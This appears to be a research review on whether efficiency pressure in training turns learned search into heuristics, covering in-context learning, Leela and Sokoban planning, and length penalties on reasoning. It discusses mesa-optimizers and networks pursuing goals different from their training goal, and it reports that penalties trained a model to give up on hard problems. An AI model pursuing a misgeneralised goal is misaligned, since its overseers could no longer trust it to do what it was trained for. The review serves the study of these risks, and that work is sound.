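Here g predicts the label from the query alone, using what it memorized in training. The other predictor, h, averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples similar to the query. The gate α can vary by input, and training sets it to favour whichever predictor has made smaller errors on that input.

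The memory predictor improves with each example of a particular input. With C possible labels and N examples, its loss exceeds the best possible loss by roughly (C − 1)/2 × (ln N)/N. For ten labels, this is about 0.21 after 100 examples and about 0.004 after 10,000. The in-context predictor doesn't improve in the same way, because irrelevant labels in the context keep its error from falling below a minimum. If the memory predictor can eventually get below that minimum, the gate switches to it, and it does so sooner for inputs that appear more often.

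Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on data with five common classes and five rare ones. As the training set grew, in-context learning disappeared first for the common classes. For a while, the network showed bypass, answering from memory on common classes and from context on rare ones. With still more data, it memorised the rare classes too. When they doubled the noise in the inputs, memory never became reliable enough to replace in-context learning, which did not fade.

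The theory leaves out the case that Singh and colleagues studied in 2023, in which both methods could in principle do equally well. In some of their own experiments on such cases, Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning persisted or coexisted with memory. In-context learning may fade in other cases because attention is imprecise, since methods that are equal in theory may not be equal in a trained network.

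They also tested Google's Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained it further on eight questions about where people live, including one with the answer that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then stated in the prompt that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an invented city, and asked again. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, while the retrained one sometimes gave the memorised city. The test only covered conflicts between memorised answers and the prompt for eight people, so it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to learn from context.

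### Words the network has never seen

A network can keep in-context learning for familiar words and lose it for new ones. A reader of "the gluck is wug" can tell from position alone that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. Anand, Lepori and colleagues call this ability structural in-context learning in *Dual Process Learning* (2024). They test for it by replacing a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) with random numbers, so that the network has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

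They applied the test to saved versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the model's activations, then tried them on sentences with random embeddings. Accuracy on these sentences rose early in training and then fell to chance. In sentences such as "the happy is dog", the probes increasingly classified words by their usual part of speech rather than their position. A probe can't establish how the model uses the information, but the change suggests that stored knowledge about each word was crowding out clues from the sentence.

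Anand and colleagues found that, in a small artificial language, structural in-context learning always vanished, while ordinary in-context learning survived in most versions of the task. Ten percent of the words in this language could be either nouns or adjectives, so a network that relied on memory alone could get at most 95% right. When no words were ambiguous, no in-context solution emerged.

Penalising the size of the weights, the 2023 remedy, did not preserve structural in-context learning. Resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps did, because it repeatedly erased what the network had stored about each word. This also prevented the network from memorising useful facts. Resetting the embeddings only during an initial period and then training normally produced a network that used memory for common words and context for rare or new ones. A general method can therefore last alongside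 specialised ones if training establishes it firmly enough before memorisation takes over.

The ability was also fairly easy to produce in an existing language model, GPT-2. Anand and colleagues trained it for 2,000 more steps, replacing about a tenth of the words with random embeddings in each step and restoring the original embeddings afterward. The model became much better at simple logical arguments containing words it had never seen. Ordinary further training on the same text had no such effect. GPT-2 may already have had most of the necessary machinery and only failed to apply it to unfamiliar embeddings, though the experiment doesn't rule out that the training built something new.

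### When training moves the other way

Training does not always end in memorisation. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares in-context learning and memorisation to two ways in which organisms adapt. A water flea grows a protective helmet when it detects chemicals from predators, much as a network adjusts to its context. A species can also evolve a fixed trait over generations that needs no trigger. Biologists expect flexible traits when the environment keeps changing but gives reliable cues, and fixed traits when it stays the same.

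The researchers varied both conditions in two tasks, predicting points on a sine wave from ten examples and giving Omniglot characters one of two labels. They made the environment less stable by changing the sine wave or the labels during training, and made cues less reliable by adding noise to the examples in the context. The results largely followed the biological pattern. Networks relied on memory when the task stayed fixed, and on context when the task kept changing and the examples were accurate.

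In one exception, which bears directly on premise 1, the network kept using the Omniglot examples when they were perfectly reliable, even though the labels never changed. Biologists expect a flexible trait to disappear in such conditions because it takes energy to maintain. Ku and colleagues suggest that the equivalent burden for a transformer "may be negligible", which fits the fact that a forward pass uses a fixed amount of compute. However, they trained for only 50,000 steps, a thousandth of the number in the longest runs in 2023. They also point out that memorising all the labels may have been too difficult, so the network might have switched later.

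The direction of change depended on the task. With fixed Omniglot labels, networks began with in-context learning and gradually moved towards memory. With a sine wave that changed moderately over time, they began with memory and later learned to use the context. Ku and colleagues attribute this to how hard each method is to learn. Memorising 1,623 labels takes a lot of data, while matching two images is easy for attention. For sine waves, a network can quickly store one approximate curve but needs a more complex mechanism to fit a new curve to ten points.

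The researchers measured this difficulty by training a network on data that favoured only one of the methods and adding up its loss over the whole run. In each task, networks first adopted the method with the lower total. Changing the difficulty also changed the order. When the researchers cut the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100, networks memorised first and later switched to in-context learning.

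The environment was slightly unstable, which may explain why the second switch seems to contradict the results from 2023. Each character's label had a 0.05% chance of changing at every step, so it typically changed about 25 times during the run. Memorised labels kept going out of date, whereas the examples in the context were right 95% of the time. A network can therefore learn heuristics first and replace them with run-time computation if they need constant correction.

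Training on more tasks can also lead a network to learn a general method. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression, in which the network sees examples of a linear relationship and predicts the next value. Each prompt used a relationship drawn from a fixed pool. With a small pool, the network treated every problem as if it came from the pool, and failed on those that didn't. Beyond a certain pool size, its predictions matched those of ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear relationship, and it could solve new problems.

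With enough tasks in the training pool, the transformers learned a general method, even though a predictor that knew the pool exactly would have done better on the training data. Such a predictor would have needed the examples only to identify which stored relationship applied.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues explain such shifts as a trade-off between loss and complexity in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They compare a predictor that memorises the training tasks with one that has learned the general pattern behind them. The memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks but is more complex, because it has to store every task. Early in training, the trade-off favours the simpler predictor. As training continues, the memorising predictor's small saving in loss adds up over more examples until it outweighs the extra complexity.

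As an invented example, suppose that memorising takes 10,000 more bits to specify than the general method and reduces loss by 0.001 bits per example. The total reduction in loss outweighs the extra bits after 10 million examples. If the number of tasks doubles, the memorising predictor needs about twice as many extra bits. If it also reduces loss by only half as much per example, the switch comes after 40 million examples, four times as many. Wurgaft and colleagues find that the time before memorisation takes over does grow faster than the number of tasks.

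Complexity here means description length, not running time, so the time charge from premise 1 plays no part in this explanation either.

### Whether an in-context learner is an optimizer

Losing in-context learning counts as losing an internal optimizer only if the network was optimizing before. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that some transformers do optimize. They trained networks to predict the next item in sequences where a hidden rule produces each item from the previous one. The rule is different for each sequence. They propose that the network builds a small model of the rule as it processes a sequence and improves that model by gradient descent, without changing its own weights.

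Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the items in the sequence, and let Φ be the small model's guess at the rule, so that it predicts Φs as the successor of s. The internal objective after t items is the total squared error so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ)², summed over i from 1 to t − 1

Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4. Each item is double the last, so Φ should be 2 and the next item should be 8. Gradient descent might start at Φ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. Its first three steps bring Φ to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the predicted next item goes from 4 to 6 to 7, approaching 8.

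von Oswald and colleagues prove that one attention layer of a simplified type can carry out one such step, provided each position contains both the current item and the previous one. A stack of layers can come close to the best possible answer. When they examined trained networks, probes could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the output of the first layer. The networks had therefore learned to combine neighbouring items in the way the theory requires. This preparation is also useful for simple copying, so it doesn't identify gradient descent on its own. But the researchers report that the whole process in their trained networks corresponds to gradient-based optimization.

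Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extend the theory to more realistic networks in *Softmax > Linear*. Most earlier results concerned regression and linear attention, a simplified version of the attention in standard transformers. They prove that one layer of standard attention can perform a step of gradient descent for classification too, and find that trained one-layer networks behave much like this solution. The step measures similarity between examples more flexibly than the linear version, and its size adapts to the context.

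The resulting formula makes it harder to say what counts as optimization, because the same calculation can be described as a step of gradient descent or as a similarity-weighted vote. In the solution that Dragutinović and colleagues derive, the network averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query, and turns the result into probabilities. Chan and colleagues use almost the same weighted average as a simple model of copying from the context.

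Several steps in sequence would be better evidence of an optimizer, because the network would have to improve on an earlier guess. However, a network could reach the same answer without iterating. In the doubling example, dividing 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 by 1² + 2² gives the rule in one calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a new type of layer that finds the best-fitting rule this way. Evidence from artificial sequences also doesn't establish that language models use gradient descent internally.

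An in-context learner of this kind would fit the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer fairly well, since it searches for the setting of Φ that scores best on an internal objective. But that objective is to predict the sequence accurately, which is nearly what the base optimizer rewards, and it doesn't involve plans or events outside the sequence.

The learner that faded in the two-layer network was even simpler. It compared an image with two others and copied a label, which by Vendrov's definition is a search over two candidates. The strategy that replaced it during training still chose between the two labels in the context, but scored them using stored knowledge of which label belonged to the character.

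## Chess and Sokoban networks that play without a programmed search

Chess and Sokoban call for more planning than matching an image and copying its label, because a good move can depend on what will happen many turns later. In Sokoban, for example, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. If efficiency pressure turns search into heuristics, a network that has to play these games without a programmed search should end up with good heuristics and no planning.

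In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a chess network without a hand-written search would have to learn something like a tree search, which tries out moves, then replies to those moves, and so on. The network would then be a mesa-optimizer. Their example was a DQN, a network that learns by reinforcement to estimate the value of each available action. They assumed reasonable limits on computation, presumably because a large enough network could store an answer for every position.

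To test this, researchers have to train a network that plays well without a programmed search, and then look inside it.

### Learning a search engine's judgements

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network with no programmed search to imitate Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 8,864 days to compute one after another.

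The largest transformer had 270 million weights in 16 layers. It learned to predict which of 128 equal bands between 0% and 100% contained Stockfish's estimate. A short program chooses each move by running the network on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picking the one with the highest expected value. The program and network together therefore compare moves only one turn deep, and any further look-ahead would have to happen inside the network.

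Memorised positions can't explain how well the network played, because almost every game soon reaches a position that is not in the training data. Only 1.33% of the test puzzles began from a position in the training set. The researchers compared their network with Stockfish and two other engines, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, whose networks normally guide a programmed tree search. In the table, a policy network gives each move a probability, and a simulation is one pass down the tree of possible moves.

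| Player | Programmed search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-weight transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

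Without a programmed search, the transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Search still helps a lot, adding about 570 points to Leela's rating and about 690 to AlphaZero's. The transformer finished 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, a gap at which the weaker player should score about 9%. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the players differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so small differences in the table mean little. They don't know whether a larger network would close the gap with Stockfish.

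For premise 2 of the efficiency argument, this means that whatever the network learned is much faster than search but not as good. The transformer takes about 0.06 seconds per position, and Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds. By Millidge's formula for amortised optimization, the transformer must evaluate about 520 million positions before the time it saves equals the time spent on Stockfish's estimates, not counting training time.

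Some of the remaining failures involve following a plan through. When several moves all lead to a certain win, they fall into the same top band, so the network doesn't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. It also has no record of its earlier choices, so it may switch between winning plans on every turn and occasionally fail to win. The researchers dealt with this by calling Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. The failure comes partly from the training data, which gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%. A chess master also noticed occasional tactical mistakes. Other programs may punish these more severely than people do, which is one possible reason the network's Lichess rating against bots was only 2299.

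In smaller models with the same number of weights, accuracy on puzzles generally rose with depth up to 16 layers. It was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16, then fell slightly with 32. A search that runs across layers would need depth, but so would many other calculations.

### Unfamiliar boards

A programmed search applies the same rules to any position, so unusual positions should help show whether a network has learned something similar. The variant Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game. The smallest of the three main networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained, with 9 million weights, was rated 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960.

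Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a wider set of tests on a network with about 270 million weights, which they trained to output Stockfish's preferred move directly. They first removed about 2.5 million positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data. The network chose Stockfish's top move 70.5% of the time on ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of the time on puzzles with the unusual sets of pieces, where nearly all its moves were legal.

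The network did much worse on more extreme boards, built to give White up to four rooks and 15 knights against a lone king. About 90% of its moves were still legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's top ten. Many different moves may win in such positions, so the 13.8% figure probably overstates how badly the network played. In full games of Chess960, the network was weaker than programs that search, although the gap was smaller in games against Lichess users.

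These results fall between success and failure on a new maze. They also can't show whether the network searches. A learned search would have to judge the positions it reached, and because those judgements would also come from training, they could be wrong on a board with 15 knights even if the search worked perfectly.

Heuristics can also handle some problems that a short search can't. In a single, selected example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), another chess transformer, CF-240M, found the only drawing move in a position that depended on a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent can't break. Looking a fixed number of moves ahead doesn't prove that a fortress will hold, but a network can learn what fortresses look like.

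None of these experiments shows an internal optimizer disappearing. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on the results of Stockfish's search, and the transformer had no search of its own to lose when training began. It may have learned heuristics that replace Stockfish's search, or a compressed version of the search, and its play would look much the same in either case.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

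Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network with the programmed search switched off. The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It has a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares, much as a language model has for each word. It learned to reproduce the move choices of a tree search guided by an earlier network. Training therefore rewarded it for giving a search's answer in a single forward pass, where the efficiency argument predicts heuristics.

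In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't anticipate the checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

To test this, the researchers changed the board slightly, for example by removing a piece. They selected changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on a smaller, weaker version's choice, so that the changes would have little effect on simple heuristics. They then used a method called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original board, replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board, and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell.

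The square the researchers had altered mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the late layers. In between, the third move's square became unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. Patching the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55.

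One attention head in a late layer of the network often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square, where the network needs it to choose a move. Zeroing this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers blocked those heads from carrying information out of the third move's square, the odds fell by at least as much in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

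Given the square of the first move, a probe could identify the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with only 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this suggests that the network represents the third move and uses it.

This is strong evidence that training did not reduce Leela to heuristics about the current position, but it applies to a selected set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. Sacrifices were common among these, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In ordinary positions, Leela may rely on simpler heuristics, which would count as bypass.

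Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in their experiments. They did not test whether Leela compares different lines, which they would call search. Looking several moves down a single promising line is planning by Wentworth's definition, but it barely counts as search by Vendrov's.

### Comparing lines, and ignoring the answer

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined the missing comparison between alternative lines of play. He collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. The late attention head also passed information back along each line separately. This looks like a small search, in which the prospects of one line affect how likely the network is to choose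 another.

Cruz also found look-ahead beyond the third move, with effects from the fifth and seventh moves, although probes read the seventh with low accuracy. The same head seemed to respond to certain sequences of squares wherever they occurred in the line, so the network apparently reuses one mechanism at several distances. But that head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another mattered more when it didn't. Cruz concludes that he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A collection of heuristics about short sequences of moves might well have separate parts for checkmates, but a general tree search would have less reason to.

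In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They broke its calculations down into features, such as "an enemy rook covers this square", and found the hundred that most affected each candidate move. The sets for the network's top two moves overlapped by only about 7%, or 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move. Leela therefore seems to evaluate each move largely separately and in parallel. This is weaker evidence of search than it may appear, because any policy network scores all the legal moves, even one that does so without looking ahead.

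In one position that Lin and colleagues traced, White could checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers switched off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had put too much weight on defence.

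Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that this kind of mistake is common in the older network too. They worked out what move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer, and found thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

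The errors arose after the look-ahead. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward layer overturned it. Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, checks or captures, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favour safe play. When they adjusted the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

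Here the heuristics and the look-ahead both run in the same forward pass, and the heuristics determine the final move. This resembles bypass in that the network doesn't act on the result of its planning, but it saves no computation because the look-ahead still runs. The last layer improves play overall. In the researchers' tournament, moves read off just before that layer earned a rating of 1670, while the full network reached 2268.

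Forgotten puzzles also limit what anyone can conclude from a network's mistakes. An experimenter who saw Leela miss a checkmate in two moves might decide that it can't look ahead, even though the correct line was present one layer earlier.

All of these studies examine finished networks, so they can't show whether look-ahead grew or shrank during training. They do show that heuristics about the current position haven't fully replaced it. Leela handles several lines of play at once in a single pass, which is consistent with training having streamlined its search, but nobody has shown that it began with a search that used more computation.

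### How Sokoban networks build a plan

Sokoban gives researchers a clearer view of planning because the whole plan is visible on the board. The player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a careless early move can make the level unsolvable.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network for such tasks that behaves much like a planner although they gave it no planning procedure. It is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and carries a hidden state, a set of stored activations, from one step to the next. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, so it receives no separate program for predicting the effects of its moves. Like a looped transformer, it needs only one copy of a repeated search step.

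Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside this agent. They trained probes to read planning-related concepts from its activations and followed how plans formed. They then intervened on the plans and found that the plans affected the agent's behaviour. The planning process strongly resembled a parallel bidirectional search, which works forwards from the starting point and backwards from the goal at the same time.

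They also found that these plans emerged in training together with the ability to benefit from extra computation at run time. This benefit is itself evidence of planning, because an agent that had stored a route for each level would gain nothing from more computation, whereas a search could use it to extend or improve its plan. Training therefore developed planning in this agent, while the efficiency argument implies that planning should have been removed.

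In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out the mechanism in a recurrent Sokoban network. The network's hidden state contains many grids of numbers, called channels, laid over the level. Some of these, which they call path channels, each stand for a direction. A high value on a square in the "right" channel means that a box will be pushed right from that square.

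The network extends these plans using kernels, small grids of weights that calculate each square's new value from those around it. Pushing a box right moves it one square, so the kernel for that move extends the plan one square to the right. The kernels hold part of a learned model of what each action does. They extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and obstacles receive negative values.

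Suppose a corridor has five squares in a row, with a box on the first and its target on the fifth. The plan needs a push to the right on squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network could mark square 1 and then square 2 working forwards, while also marking square 4 and then square 3 working backwards. This would complete the plan in two rounds, while building it from one end would take four. Because parallel bidirectional search needs fewer rounds, a network under time pressure might learn it before learning to do without search.

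This design may also be fairly easy for gradient descent to reach. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a complex optimization algorithm would be hard to find through small improvements, because it might bring no benefit until much of it was in place. But a kernel that extends a plan by one square seems useful by itself, and repeating it gives longer plans. This is a guess about training, because the mechanism only explains how the finished network works.

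An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that the network's internal plan affected its behaviour and predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. The network revised the plan over the first few steps of a level, making it longer and more accurate. The researchers also used what they had learned to extend the network to much larger levels than those it had trained on.

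### Paying for time to think

In the 2024 study, the network sometimes paces at the start of a level, moving in a cycle that achieves nothing on the board. Each move gives it another round of computation, so pacing lets it plan for longer before it touches a box. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training rewards this behaviour.

Sokoban training usually subtracts a small amount of reward for every move, so it is an unusually direct test of premise 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each move subtracts 0.1 and finishing a level adds 10. Four moves of pacing then lose 0.4, which is worthwhile if they raise the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. A few more rounds of planning could easily do that, because a wrong push can make a level impossible. If the penalty were ten times larger, the same pacing would have to raise the chance by more than 40 percentage points.

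A time penalty can therefore coexist with search, and training can even teach an agent to accept the penalty in return for more time to plan. The penalty still pushes the agent to plan quickly, and it would discourage pacing on easy levels, where the first plan is already good enough. However, it applies to moves, not to the computation within each move. An agent would score higher if it could plan just as well without pacing, but it would gain nothing by no longer planning unless it also took fewer moves.

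The Sokoban evidence counts against replacement, because the represented plans affect what the agent does and the network can work on unfamiliar, larger levels. The plans' effect on play also makes bypass unlikely as a general description, though the agent might still use stored responses for common arrangements of boxes. Streamlining fits best. The search takes little compute, but, as with Leela, these studies do not show that it once took more.

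If the diversity argument is right, a network trained on few levels should store routes instead of learning to plan. Training the same network on different numbers of levels, and then intervening on its plans as Bush and colleagues did, would show how many levels it takes before planning becomes advantageous.

### Whether a game-playing planner has its own objective

The Sokoban networks nearly meet the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer. They represent the target squares and plan backwards from them, and because the targets differ between levels, the same procedure works for many specific goals. But a network that extends its plans outwards from boxes and targets may never compare two complete routes. If it doesn't, its planning fits Wentworth's idea of search better than Vendrov's.

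Leela is harder to classify. It represents future moves and apparently weighs alternative lines, but Jenner and colleagues don't have a precise account of the algorithm, and nobody has identified the criterion by which it would score a line. They suggest that Leela could serve as a test bed for studying the risks of learned optimization. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that producing a mesa-optimizer in the systems of the time would probably require a set-up designed for the purpose, whereas Leela's developers were only trying to build a strong chess engine.

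Safety researchers worry about a network that pursues a goal different from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things. Both goals score equally well in training, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would tell them apart. The Sokoban and chess studies did not find a goal that differs from the training goal in this way. The plans they describe put boxes on targets or win chess games, and extend no further than the level or the game.

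On the forgotten puzzles, Leela does depart from what training would reward. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets on these puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its weight to the correct move. The network's look-ahead agreed with that target, but the late preference for safe play, which looks more like a learned heuristic than a search, pulled the network away from it.

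## Language models trained to reason in fewer written steps

Developers can penalize a language model's written reasoning token by token, which they can't do with look-ahead inside a chess network. Length penalties are therefore the closest that current training comes to the penalty on run-time computation in premise 1. Some researchers have gone further and trained models to answer without any written steps.

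### When a shorter, less accurate answer wins

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports what a plain penalty did to Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta that had learned to solve arithmetic word problems step by step. Reinforcement learning then gave each answer the reward

(1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − 0.005 × number of tokens

The average reward is therefore the model's accuracy minus 0.005 times its average length. The table applies this formula to the published results on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and on GSM-Hard, a harder set from outside the training distribution.

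| Problems | Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
| GSM8K | 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| GSM8K | 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 0 | 15.3% | 97.3 | −0.33 |
| GSM-Hard | 30 | 12.2% | 59.7 | −0.18 |
| GSM-Hard | 50 | 8.1% | 39.5 | −0.12 |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell by a third while the reward went up. Under this formula, 20 extra tokens increase the reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, and the model's longer reasoning didn't achieve that. On GSM-Hard, accuracy fell by almost half, and a wrong answer of a single token would have received a reward of −0.005, which is higher than the average for a real attempt. A penalty that also applies to wrong answers can therefore train a model to stop attempting hard problems.

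The result changes if the penalty applies only to correct answers, as in *Think Dense, Not Long*. Suppose the penalty is still 0.005 per token and correct answers are as long as the average answer. On GSM8K, the original, longer reasoning then gets a higher average reward (0.539 × (1 − 0.392), or about 0.33) than the shortened reasoning (0.356 × (1 − 0.147), or about 0.30).

Even a mild penalty on length lowers accuracy somewhat. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that a fixed penalty makes a model stop too early. Let A(L) be the model's accuracy when it reasons for L tokens, and λ the penalty per token. The reward A(L) − λL is highest where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. If accuracy levels off gradually, the model stops when further reasoning would still help a little. The paper proposes rewarding length early in training and phasing in the penalty, so that the model learns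 to solve the problems before it learns to be brief.

### Savings on easy problems and losses on hard ones

With gentler penalties, models can often shorten their reasoning a great deal without losing accuracy. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes training two reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, at several penalty strengths. On the training problems, stronger penalties cut the number of tokens by up to 50% and left accuracy unchanged from before training. Weaker penalties cut fewer tokens but raised accuracy, so the model with the largest cut missed an improvement that the same training could have brought with a weaker penalty.

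*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports a similar result on new problems similar in kind to those used in training. Reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,096 tokens shortened the answers, and adding a length penalty shortened them further while preserving accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

How much a model can shorten its reasoning depends on how hard the problems are for it. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a 7-billion-weight model still answered GSM8K questions correctly after losing 90% of its reasoning, apparently because the questions were too simple to need more. A 1.5-billion-weight model shortened its answers much less. According to the paper, accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model's ability allows. Most of a long chain of thought on an easy question may be repetition and needless checking, so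 a model could lose 90% of it without losing any search that mattered.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several ways of applying the penalty. Penalizing the length of the whole answer cut reasoning by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9 points. A fixed penalty on every step severely hurt performance on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. The recommended method was as accurate as a version that spread the penalty evenly over the steps, and its average length was about 25% shorter (3,486 tokens instead of 4,676).

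The losses may be avoidable. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes them mainly to flaws in the reinforcement learning rather than to the penalty itself. It uses one of the simplest penalties, a cut-off at 4,000 tokens, and changes the training procedure. It reports outputs more than 70% shorter, with better accuracy than earlier shortening methods. If this is right, some of the losses in other experiments are weak evidence about whether the models needed their longer reasoning. However, both training and testing focused on mathematics.

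Long reasoning can also make a single answer less reliable. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) measures the accuracy of one sampled answer separately from the accuracy of the model's most frequent answer. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, gets it right four times and gives six different wrong answers. Its most frequent answer is correct, although most of its answers are wrong. In the experiments, the most frequent answer kept getting more accurate as average length increased, even where single answers stopped improving or got worse. A length penalty could therefore raise the measured accuracy of single answers by making them less scattered, while the model lost some of the ability it had gained from longer reasoning.

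### Whether models learn to spend more where they need to

Length penalties that vary with difficulty are meant to preserve long reasoning where cutting it might harm accuracy, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the strength of the penalty on a correct answer by s^γ, where s is how often the model solves the problem and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, the penalty is nine times as strong for a problem the model solves 90% of the time as for one it solves 10% of the time. Answers well below the maximum length receive no penalty.

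Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, used a similar rule and cut average token use by about half. Compared with models trained with a fixed budget or a uniform penalty, their model used fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones, where it was also more accurate. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports that its method made reasoning much shorter on easy problems without harming performance, and longer and more accurate on hard ones.

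This is close to bypass, since the model answers familiar questions briefly and still reasons at length about difficult ones. But it learned to estimate difficulty from its training problems, and a new problem can look easy when it is hard. Good results on hard mathematics therefore don't show that a model will reason at length when an unfamiliar kind of task requires it.

A problem's difficulty doesn't perfectly predict how much reasoning is useful either. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length affects accuracy mainly on questions that a model solves some of the time. On these questions, accuracy is highest near the average length of the correct answers and falls when reasoning is much shorter or longer. Rewarding length directly can also produce ever longer answers that repeat themselves in cycles. A model that writes more on hard problems may therefore only be adding text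 that doesn't help it solve them.

*Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes an experiment that penalized longer latent reasoning, in which a model carries out its intermediate steps in activations instead of words. The penalty compares only correct answers to the same question and averages zero across them, so in principle the model can raise its total reward only by becoming more accurate. Even so, the penalty by itself could lead the model to give up accuracy for shorter reasoning.

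### Taking the written steps away

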